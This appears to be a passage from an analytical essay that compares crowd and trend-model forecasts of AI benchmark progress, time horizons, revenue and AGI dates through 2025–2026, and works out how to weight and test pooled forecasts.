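*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gave trend forecasts for three of these benchmarks in February 2025. The paper first fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. It then fitted a sigmoid from Elo rating to benchmark score.

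They chose this method after testing six on older data from 38 models. Each method predicted the scores of later frontier models from earlier ones. The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Replacing the release date with training compute raised the error to 19.7 points, and predicting the score directly from the date raised it to 12.5. One method did better, at 8.2 points, but it needs each model's scores on many benchmarks, which are harder to find than Elo ratings. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

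Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts each for SWE-bench and Cybench, one for models in a simple standard set-up and one for the best publicly reported scores. The second is the right comparison because the survey asked about the best scores. For RE-Bench they made only one forecast. All the forecasts were for January 2026, within weeks of the survey's date.

| Benchmark | Crowd | Trend model | Result | Errors |
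|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | Same sign, both too high |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% | Same sign, both too low |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | Same sign, both too low |

Pimpale and colleagues did not forecast OSWorld or FrontierMath, so the crowd's results on those two have no counterpart.

The crowd and the trend model missed in the same direction on all three benchmarks, so the average of their forecasts couldn't beat the better one on any of them. Across all three, the crowd missed by an average of 12% of the actual score, the trend model by 21% and an equal average of the two by 16%. Without RE-Bench, the trend model was the most accurate, missing by 14% against the crowd's 17%, and the average was again in between.

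The causes of the shared errors differ by benchmark. On SWE-bench, Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, while some survey respondents argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Both arguments lead to a forecast in the high 80s. But in Epoch AI's own runs, only 87% of the problems had been solved by any model. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, so it doubted that they were holding scores down. If the true share is higher, the crowd and the trend model both assumed the wrong ceiling.

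The crowd and the trend model both seem to have been too low on Cybench, for unrelated reasons. Some of the crowd thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The trend model was fitted to a period when, as Pimpale and colleagues themselves noted, few developers had tried hard to score well on Cybench, and the best reported results were not far above those from their simple set-up. Different reasoning doesn't improve a pooled forecast when the individual forecasts err in the same direction.

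The comparison on RE-Bench is less even. The trend model used scores from METR, which had made little effort to get the best out of each AI system, so the model's forecast was for a weaker set-up than the one in the survey. The final score also covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Even so, the forecast of 0.73, from a starting score of 0.61, was a serious underestimate. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because they fitted it almost entirely to models that came before reasoning models.

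They also predicted when scores would pass certain levels. Their central date for human-expert performance on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level about a year before the central date. This was within the interval, but an interval of nearly eight years rules out very little. For 90% on SWE-bench, they gave March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The score of 80.9% at the end of 2025 was consistent with that forecast.

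Their forecasts for the simple set-up, 54% on SWE-bench and 55% on Cybench, can't be scored against record results. To score them, someone would have to run the models of January 2026 in the same set-up.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

Later estimates of the doubling time in METR's trend range from 89 days to 4.5 months, all shorter than the seven months in its 2025 paper. Forecasts for 2026 that used the seven-month figure were too low.

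*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had raised the forecast from the long-run trend's figure of just under 20 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, as second-hand reports suggest, her adjustment was in the right direction but too small. The trend would then have been too low by at least one doubling, and her forecast by about three quarters of one.

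For the 80% horizon, the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. These imply doubling times of about 216, 209 and 255 days respectively. The expert and superforecaster figures are very close to the 207 days of METR's long-run trend, but answers to another question in the same survey suggest that the panelists may not have simply extended that trend.

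The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The 207-day trend gets there in September 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. For the experts, going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means a doubling time of between two and a half and just over three years. So their short-range forecast agrees with the old trend, but their long-range one assumes that growth will slow sharply. (Medians for two questions can come from different people, so no single panelist need have held both views.)

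Nobody seems to have published a forecast from the seven-month trend for this exact question. The closest published model forecast is much more aggressive. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated that the project's April 2025 model implied an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026 if progress kept to the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. The project didn't endorse this as its forecast, since it already believed that progress was slower than in the scenario.

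| Question for the end of 2026 | Human forecast | Model forecast | Outcome so far | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% horizon | 24 hours (Cotra) | Just under 20 hours (long-run trend) | About 40 hours, second-hand | Same sign, both too low |
| Longest 80% horizon | 3.4 hours (median expert) | About 120 hours (*AI 2027* pace) | About 8 hours, inferred | Opposite signs |

The eight hours in the last row is the rough estimate made earlier from the 50% horizon. If the question counts only values from METR's old set of tasks, the final record could stay near May's 3 hours 6 minutes, which is much closer to the panel's medians.

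The 80% horizon is the only question here on which the crowd and trend forecasts missed in opposite directions, and even there pooling would hardly have helped. An equal average, in log units, of the experts' 3.4 hours and the trend forecast's 120 hours is 20 hours. That is 1.3 doublings above the estimated outcome of eight hours, while the experts were 1.2 doublings below it. An equal average of two opposite misses beats both only if the larger miss is less than three times the smaller, and here it is just over three times as large. The outcome is too uncertain to say whether the average or the experts' forecast was closer.

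Whether a trend model errs in the same direction as the crowd depends a lot on the model. The seven-month line and the *AI 2027* curve were both fitted to METR's data, but the line would have given almost the same answer as the panel, while the curve was far above the panel's.

### The case for following the trend

The best argument for trusting a trend model over a crowd is that crowd forecasts of AI progress have usually been too low. Superforecasters and experts underestimated AI performance on MMLU, MATH and the mathematical olympiad. The 2025 survey, whose respondents expected rapid progress, was still too low on four of five benchmarks, although two of those misses were tiny. Averaging in more human forecasts can't remove an error that most forecasters share.

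The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made the same kind of mistake again late in 2025, when it forecast top scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute says that later scores may be lower because the problems change, but that the question will resolve to at least 33%.

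This miss is easy to overstate because, as a commenter points out, the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the best models had solved one each and three between them. The median forecast amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts were off by about three. With so few problems, luck in which ones a model can solve can change the score a lot. There was no published trend forecast, and a curve fitted to models that had each solved one problem would have had almost nothing to extrapolate.

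Manifold's traders have also slightly underestimated Epoch's index so far. Epoch published its 14-point slope only in September, so there is no trend forecast made in advance to compare with theirs.

A curve is also less vulnerable to a plausible story, such as the one about laboratories hiding their Cybench scores.

Still, the published trend forecasts were too low on Cybench, RE-Bench and the 50% horizon. The record supports using recent trends and being ready for faster growth much more than it supports following the curve with the longest history.

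### The case for trusting judgement over the trend

People can see that a trend is about to break. At the start of 2025, anyone following AI knew that reasoning models had arrived and that developers were training them on tasks whose answers a program can check quickly, like those in RE-Bench. Survey respondents with high RE-Bench forecasts gave these reasons, and the median forecast came within 0.03 of the result. Pimpale and colleagues also discussed reasoning models but had no way to include them in the fit.

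Judgement is also the only option when there is no trend to fit. FrontierMath was about a month old when o3 raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. A curve through those two points could predict almost anything for the following December. People who drew on their experience of other benchmarks gave a median forecast of 40%.

Forecasters can also overreact. An Epoch AI researcher says he expected more than 50% on FrontierMath, and considered 75% reasonable, because he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump. He had also assumed that models would solve nearly all the problems rated graduate level before making progress on the harder ones.

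A defender of judgement can add that using a trend also requires a lot of judgement. Someone has to choose between doubling times of 207 and 89 days, decide whether a curve bends upwards, and pick a ceiling for the benchmark. Cotra's 24-hour figure was an explicit compromise between two readings of METR's data. On this view, when a trend model did well, it was partly because a person chose the right years to fit.

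This is a fair point, but it also explains why the two sides are so often wrong at the same time. Trend modelers and survey respondents read the same charts and make similar guesses about what will change. They disagree most when a forecast relies on an unusual curve, as *AI 2027* did.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grading

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gives dated numbers for many quantities. Its team has since graded it several times, expressing each result as a pace. A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For instance, the scenario had the leading company's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October. Measured from publication in April, a rise predicted to take two months took six, which is a pace of about a third.

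Their grading of the 2025 predictions put the overall pace at about 0.65. The details vary a lot:

- **SWE-bench Verified.** The scenario went from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Time horizon.** The 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published.
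- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Speed-up of AI research.** This was behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

The time horizon has two paces because the published graph contained an error that made growth look too fast. Readers who compared the graph with METR's data in 2025, including the commenters in tdo's thread, were checking the faulty curve. The corrected comparison is fairer to the model, but it gives the authors a second try, because they chose the central run and adjusted for METR's new task set after the results were in. The better number for testing published forecasts is therefore 0.66.

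The overall pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged over categories and got 0.65. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a higher mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. The authors give sensible reasons for preferring categories, but outsiders would do better to read the result as a range.

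Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9 by August. Part of that rise may come from their dropping the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which presumably included SWE-bench, where progress had been especially slow. They now called their prediction about public concern over AI their biggest error, since concern had barely changed in the survey they were using. They also counted as a miss the scenario's prediction that China would by then have merged its AI projects and given them priority for computing power.

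*AI 2027*, a scenario built with the help of a model, made some of the same errors as the crowd in the 2025 survey. Both were too high on SWE-bench and too low on revenue, though their questions were not exactly the same.

Predictions about companies and governments seem to fail in a different way from predictions about measured quantities. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that used extrapolation to predict human-level AI by 2027. A single reader rated three of the major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that freely available models would fade, was about what developers would decide to release.

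The biggest surprise relative to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' model came in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

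Human forecasters also guessed too low. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. METR's estimate is very uncertain, though, and if the true figure is near the bottom of its range, neither Greenblatt nor the model was far off.

The August update gives a reason to be cautious about agreement between models. Its authors had used three methods to estimate when AI would automate coding, based on time horizons, the speed-up that programmers get from AI, and company revenue. The three dates were close together, which they took as somewhat encouraging evidence that their forecast was robust. But all three methods fed into one model with the same assumptions about computing power and research, and the same people chose the numbers. They acknowledged that they might have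 unconsciously picked numbers that supported their existing views. The agreement between the three dates did not prevent the surprise in November.

### Revenue, adoption and AGI dates

Scaling models predict performance on a test. Using them to predict what companies earn, what people use or when AI can do every job requires further assumptions, and forecasts of these outcomes have been less accurate.

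Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure, the lowest share of any question.

This was partly a failure of extrapolation. The survey gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied by two or three, in line with earlier growth. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. So the crowd was already extrapolating a trend, and a simple trend model would have made the same mistake.

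In their August update, Lifland and colleagues introduce a scaling model for revenue. They fit revenue as an exponential function of Epoch's index and find that it has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold annual growth. They don't expect this to last and use five- to sevenfold growth instead, so their revenue forecast combines trend and judgement. It is too early to assess the forecast's accuracy.

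The crowd overestimated public concern. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and worries about safety to cause a spike. *AI 2027* also overestimated public concern, so both forecasts again erred in the same direction.

The survey's yes/no questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. All three levels went up. The mean Brier score of these median forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons.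 There is no trend to extrapolate for decisions like these, though a forecast of models' biological skills might have helped with the CBRN question.

The gap between test performance and useful work matters more for adoption than the direction of any forecast. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work in November. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam's criticism of METR's chart rests on the same gap, though he used little data from Anthropic, the company whose pace METR estimated to have doubled. So a forecaster who knows a model's benchmark scores to within a point can still be far off about how many people will use it, and for what.

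Forecasts of AGI, meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual work, can't be scored yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These are forecasts of what a panel will say, which can differ from forecasts of AGI itself. *Introducing LEAP* confused the two kinds of forecast when reporting a different question, and the institute changed the wording after readers objected.

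The forecast dates have not been stable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median researcher's date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Prediction markets and models based on computing power have also shifted towards earlier dates, so the earlier forecasts from all these methods were too late when judged by their later ones.

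The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By November, all of them expected AI to be able to replace a company's entire research staff in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, the one who expected the fastest progress had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

A single wrong input can make a long-range model's forecast wrong. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* examines Cotra's older model, which estimated when training a human-level AI would become affordable. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the retrospective puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and 200% growth multiplies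 it by 243. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input. She based it mainly on one study of an image-recognition task that was already easy and had little room for improvement.

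## Choosing weights when few AI questions have resolved

Cotra's older model, *biological anchors*, badly underestimated algorithmic progress. In a 2023 review of AI timelines, Epoch AI staff trusted it more than any other model and gave it half the weight. The review is one of the few published attempts to weight models and human forecasts of AI side by side. Any work that has pooled a scaling model with a crowd on AI questions and scored the result is not well known, but platforms like Metaculus and Manifold host so many questions that a small experiment would be easy to miss.

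### Epoch's weights for models and forecasters

Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially right, and each human forecast by how well calibrated they thought its source was. The forecasts all concern human-level or transformative AI, but define it somewhat differently.

| Forecast | Average weight | Chance of arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
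| *Models* | | |
| Biological anchors (computing power needed to match the brain) | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors (past years of research as failed trials) | 0.28 | 11% |
| Phase transitions (gaps between past jumps in economic growth) | 0.16 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% |
| Insights (rate of major discoveries) | 0.03 | 8% |
| **Models combined** | | **27%** |
| *Human forecasts* | | |
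| Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky's personal forecast | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 40% |
| **Human forecasts combined** | | **57%** |

The choice of weights mattered much more for the models than for the human forecasts. One person gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Applying their full sets of weights to the table gives about 41% and 16%. A linear average of the human forecasts gives between 54% and 59% whichever staff member's weights we use, because those forecasts were closer together.

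Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool, treating each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions hold. It used a log-odds pool for the human forecasts because each was already someone's overall view.

A hybrid needs a weight between the models and the human forecasts, but Epoch AI did not set one. The models' combined median was 2089, and the human median was 2045. In a linear pool, a model weight of 0.2 implies a 51% chance by 2050, and a weight of 0.8 implies 33%.

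Keeping the groups separate made sense because averaging them would have counted some of the same reasoning twice. Epoch AI saw the models as a starting point and the human forecasts as conclusions that might already take the models into account. Cotra, for example, appears in both groups and derived her personal forecast from an updated version of her own model. Staff who gave her model a high weight also tended to trust her forecast.

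### A model's output and its authors' adjustments

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* do combine a model with judgement, by running the model and then changing its answer. Their main milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the group's August 2026 update report these changes:

| Forecaster | Model's output | After adjustment |
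|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median late 2030, 90th percentile 2062 | Median mid-2032, 90th percentile 2085 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | His model median | Same median, wider spread in both directions |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | 60% and 80% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | His model median | One month earlier |

Lifland set his date later than the model's mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, forecasting 2030 for a similar milestone when the model gave December 2028. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate, but he was judging by a newer model because the milestone had not arrived.

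His caution about undiscovered mistakes was still reasonable. With its central settings, the new model put that milestone three to five years later than the old one, more because of corrections to the modelling than because of new data. For example, the old model had overlooked diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone.

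Kokotajlo instinctively expected coding automation to come sooner than the model implied. He thought his instinct was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, although he didn't trust the model much either.

Only Halstead's adjustment converts easily into a weight. If the alternative to the model is that the automated coder arrives after January 2035, cutting the probability of arrival by then from 70% to 60% gives the model a weight of 60/70, or 0.86, and cutting it from 90% to 80% gives 0.89. Converting Lifland's adjustment requires knowing what date he would have given without the model. If we average dates, his move to mid-2032 fits a weight of 0.5 on the model and a personal guess of 2034, but it also fits a weight of 0.8 and a guess of 2039.

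The model's inputs can also change faster than people's judgement of it. Three months after the December forecasts, the AI Futures Project reported that both men's medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half, largely because of new time-horizon data. This shift was about as large as Lifland's whole adjustment, but in the opposite direction.

By August each author was also choosing weights for the model's three methods of estimating when coding will be automated. The AI Futures Project gave the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because the level of uplift that would amount to full automation is clearer than the equivalent time horizon or revenue. This is a sensible way to choose a weight without a track record, but it hasn't been tested against outcomes, and the people choosing the weights also built the model.

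### Forecasts that depend on a measurement

A modeller can avoid choosing a weight by giving the model and the forecasters different parts of the question. A pilot that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters suggests this approach. One question was whether AI progress would be three times as fast in some two-year period before 2029 as it was in 2018–2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

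Participants then answered again, supposing that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. A high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have given both groups little new information, since many participants already expected one.

A trend model could supply the probability that AI reaches the month-long threshold, and people could say what follows if it does or doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives tripled progress an 18% chance if AI reaches the threshold and 4% if it does not, and a trend model gives the threshold a 50% chance. The combined forecast is 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 4% = 11%. (The 4% and 50% are invented.)

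The result still depends on trusting both the trend model and the forecaster's conditional probabilities. METR's sample was tiny, and on several questions the answers differed by orders of magnitude. This approach has no scored record either.

### How little it takes to change a learned weight

The three benchmarks for which both crowd and trend forecasts exist for the end of 2025 show how unstable a learned weight would be. For numerical forecasts, the weight w on the trend model that would have worked best is the one that minimises the sum of

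(outcome − crowd − w × (model − crowd))²

Dividing each error by the outcome puts the benchmarks on a common scale. The best weights, limited to between 0 and 1, are then:

| Benchmarks used | Best weight on the trend model |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench | 0.04 |
| Without SWE-bench Verified | 0.03 |
| Without Cybench | 0 |
| Without RE-Bench | 1 |

The weights depend on RE-Bench, where the trend model was forecasting a weaker set-up than the one in the survey. An analyst who excluded RE-Bench for that reason would go from giving the trend model almost no weight to giving it all the weight.

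Weighting experts against superforecasters is no easier. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI. They also doubt that good calibration on short-term, well-defined questions carries over to vague ones about the distant future. So even a long record on benchmark questions might give the wrong weights for a question about AGI.

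More questions would help less than their number suggests, because many have the same cause. OpenAI's o3 raised the scores on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and a single strong release can settle questions about Epoch's index and both of METR's horizons. If the results of n questions have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

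independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are worth about 1.9, and no number of them can be worth more than two.

Agreement between methods has the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues think the general shift towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, markets and models based on computing power, which they regard as independent. But researchers, traders and modellers all watched the same systems come out. Their agreement shows that the shift isn't a quirk of one method, but they could all have misread those releases.

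The best benchmarks also often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models clustered in the high 80s. With one question a year, an analyst gets perhaps two useful results from a benchmark before having to switch to another.

Near the ceiling, a crowd and a trend model will also give nearly the same forecast, so the result provides little evidence about which deserves more weight. Halving the typical gap between the two forecasts cuts D to a quarter, so the analyst needs four times as many questions to estimate the weight equally well.

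### A weight fitted before 2024

When a trend changes speed, using a weight learned from the old trend can be worse than not learning a weight at all. METR's seven-month doubling time is equivalent to 1.7 doublings a year, while a four-month doubling time is equivalent to three. The crowd's forecasts in this example are invented. Nobody could have made the earlier forecasts at the time, because METR first published time horizons in 2025.

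| Doublings in a year | Before 2024 | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Trend model, fitted to the old data | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Crowd | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Outcome | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The trend model was right in the earlier period, so an analyst using that period to set weights would give it a weight of 1. After the speed-up, its time-horizon forecast would be too short by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.9 for an equal average. The crowd's forecast would be too short by a factor of only 1.4, because some of its members had noticed reasoning models.

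A similar reversal has happened in real forecasts. An analyst who saw forecasters' large misses on MMLU and MATH in 2022 would have learned to distrust crowds, but in 2025 the survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exact, while the trend model's was far too low.

Refitting the trend with a four-month doubling time doesn't settle how much weight to give it, because the old weight came from the seven-month curve's record and the new curve has no record yet. Choosing the new curve also takes judgement. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. With his other settings fixed, the AI Futures Project's model gave 2034 for the automated coder if the horizon grew exponentially, 2030 if it did so with a doubling time of about four months, and 2029 with his preferred faster-than-exponential curve.

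An analyst could instead make old results count for less. If there are ten new questions a year and each result loses half its influence annually, the record is equivalent to at most about 30 equally weighted questions, however long it runs. That is about half the 59 questions needed to do better than equal weights in the easier of the earlier examples.

### Rules that need less data

**Equal weights** need no past results. Using them assumes that the model and the crowd have about the same expected score, which is hard to dispute when neither has a long record. The evidence behind the forecast combination puzzle also favours them in small samples. They do badly when one component is plainly worse, such as a model whose only source of uncertainty is its fitted parameters.

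**Shrinkage** starts at one half and moves towards the learned weight as results come in. Suppose the analyst believes, before seeing any results, that the best weight is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With scores near 0.15 and D at 0.04, as in the earlier examples, Bayes' rule gives approximately

weight = ½ + n / (n + 60) × (learned weight − ½)

If the learned weight is 0.9, the analyst would use 0.53 after five independent questions, 0.60 after 20 and 0.82 after 240. After 20 questions, the average costs in Brier score, compared with knowing the best weight, would be:

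| Rule | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Learned weight | 0.0075 |
| Equal weights | 0.0025 |
| Shrinkage | 0.0019 |

Shrinkage does only slightly better than equal weights, and its advantage depends on the prior being about right. It also assumes the best weight stays the same, so it would have protected the analyst only partly from the 2024 speed-up. The analyst should set n to the number of independent questions the record is equivalent to. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about seven independent ones, which lowers the weight from 0.60 to 0.54.

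**Weights by horizon** give the model less influence on more distant questions. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. One formula that fits this rule gives a trend that has lasted L years an L / (L + t) chance of lasting another t years. The analyst could use that chance as the model's weight and give the remaining weight to the crowd. For METR's faster trend, which is about three years old, the model's weight would be 0.75 for questions one year away, 0.5 for three years and 0.23 for ten.

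This rule assumes that the model is right if the trend continues and the crowd is right if the trend breaks. A real crowd forecast already allows for both possibilities, so the rule probably gives the trend too much weight. Evidence from other fields is inconclusive because the election and language-model results on timing conflict.

**A discount for a crowd that has seen the model** corrects for double counting. If people already give the model a weight of v and the analyst wants a total weight of T, the pooling weight should be

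(T − v) / (1 − v)

For Epoch's two groups, if the human forecasts already gave the models a weight v of 0.3, the analyst would add the models with a weight of 0.29 to bring their total weight to one half. This gives a 48% chance by 2050, rather than the 42% from an equal average. However, nobody has measured v for AI forecasters. The SAGE volunteers' 0.14 came from people looking at unfamiliar charts, such as exchange rates, and somebody who has followed METR's trend for a year may rely on it far more.

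Equal weights are probably the best of these for a first forecast, because the other rules need a number that the analyst would have to guess.

### A decisive test

A convincing test would register the model's, the crowd's and the hybrid's forecasts on the same questions before anyone knew the answers. The organisers would publish the model's code, the date of its latest data and the pooling rule, and would keep the weight fixed during the test. Someone with no stake in the result should choose the questions. All three forecasts should have the same time stamp, because a crowd that answers a week later may have seen a new release.

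The rules also have to cover cases where METR doesn't publish a value or Epoch revises its index. Otherwise the organisers could drop awkward questions afterwards.

To keep the crowd from seeing the model, the organisers would need to use a new one and keep its forecasts private until the crowd has answered. They could also show the model to some forecasters, chosen at random, to compare how well people and the formula weigh its forecasts in the same experiment. Asking all the forecasters which trends they had consulted would give at least a rough idea of how much those trends had already influenced the crowd's forecast.

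Requiring the hybrid to beat both components makes the test harder to pass. If the hybrid really is better than both, and each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting this, the chance that both comparisons detect it could be as low as 60%.

### How many questions it would take

For one comparison, the number of independent questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / gain)²

SD is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two Brier scores. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With an illustrative gain of 0.003 and an illustrative SD of 0.05, n is 7.84 × 278, or about 2,200. Other illustrative inputs give:

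| Gain in Brier score | SD | Independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.05 | 2,200 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 780 |
| 0.010 | 0.05 | 200 |
| 0.003 | 0.10 | 8,700 |

A gain of 0.003 is small. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the gap between Metaculus' professional forecasters and someone who always answers 50% at 0.13, more than 40 times as large.

But a hybrid may not be able to gain much more than that. For an equal-weight average, the SD is roughly the square root of the product of D and the pooled score. With a pooled score of 0.15, an SD of 0.05 implies a D of about 0.017, which means the forecasts typically differ by 13 percentage points. A pool can beat the better of its components by at most D/4, which here is 0.004.

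AI Digest's 2025 survey produced ten results usable for such a test. At that rate, collecting 2,200 would take 220 years. Asking about many thresholds on the same benchmarks would produce questions faster, but their results would be correlated. With an average correlation of only 0.01, even an unlimited number of questions would provide no more information than 100 independent ones. The smallest gain that 100 independent questions could reliably detect is 0.014, over three times this hybrid's maximum possible gain.

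The organisers could improve their chances by choosing questions on which the model and the crowd disagree. If the two have equal scores of about 0.15 and their forecasts typically differ by 30 percentage points, averaging them equally improves the score by 0.0225, and about 210 independent questions would be enough to detect that gain. The organisers would have to publish the selection rule in advance, and the result would apply only to questions with large disagreements. They would also get more information from each outcome by scoring numerical forecasts, such as the time horizon in doublings, instead of yes-or-no forecasts.

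D doesn't depend on outcomes, so the organisers can calculate it on the day both forecasts come in. If the model and the crowd typically differ by only 5 percentage points, a hybrid could gain at most about 0.0006, and there would be little reason to wait for the results.
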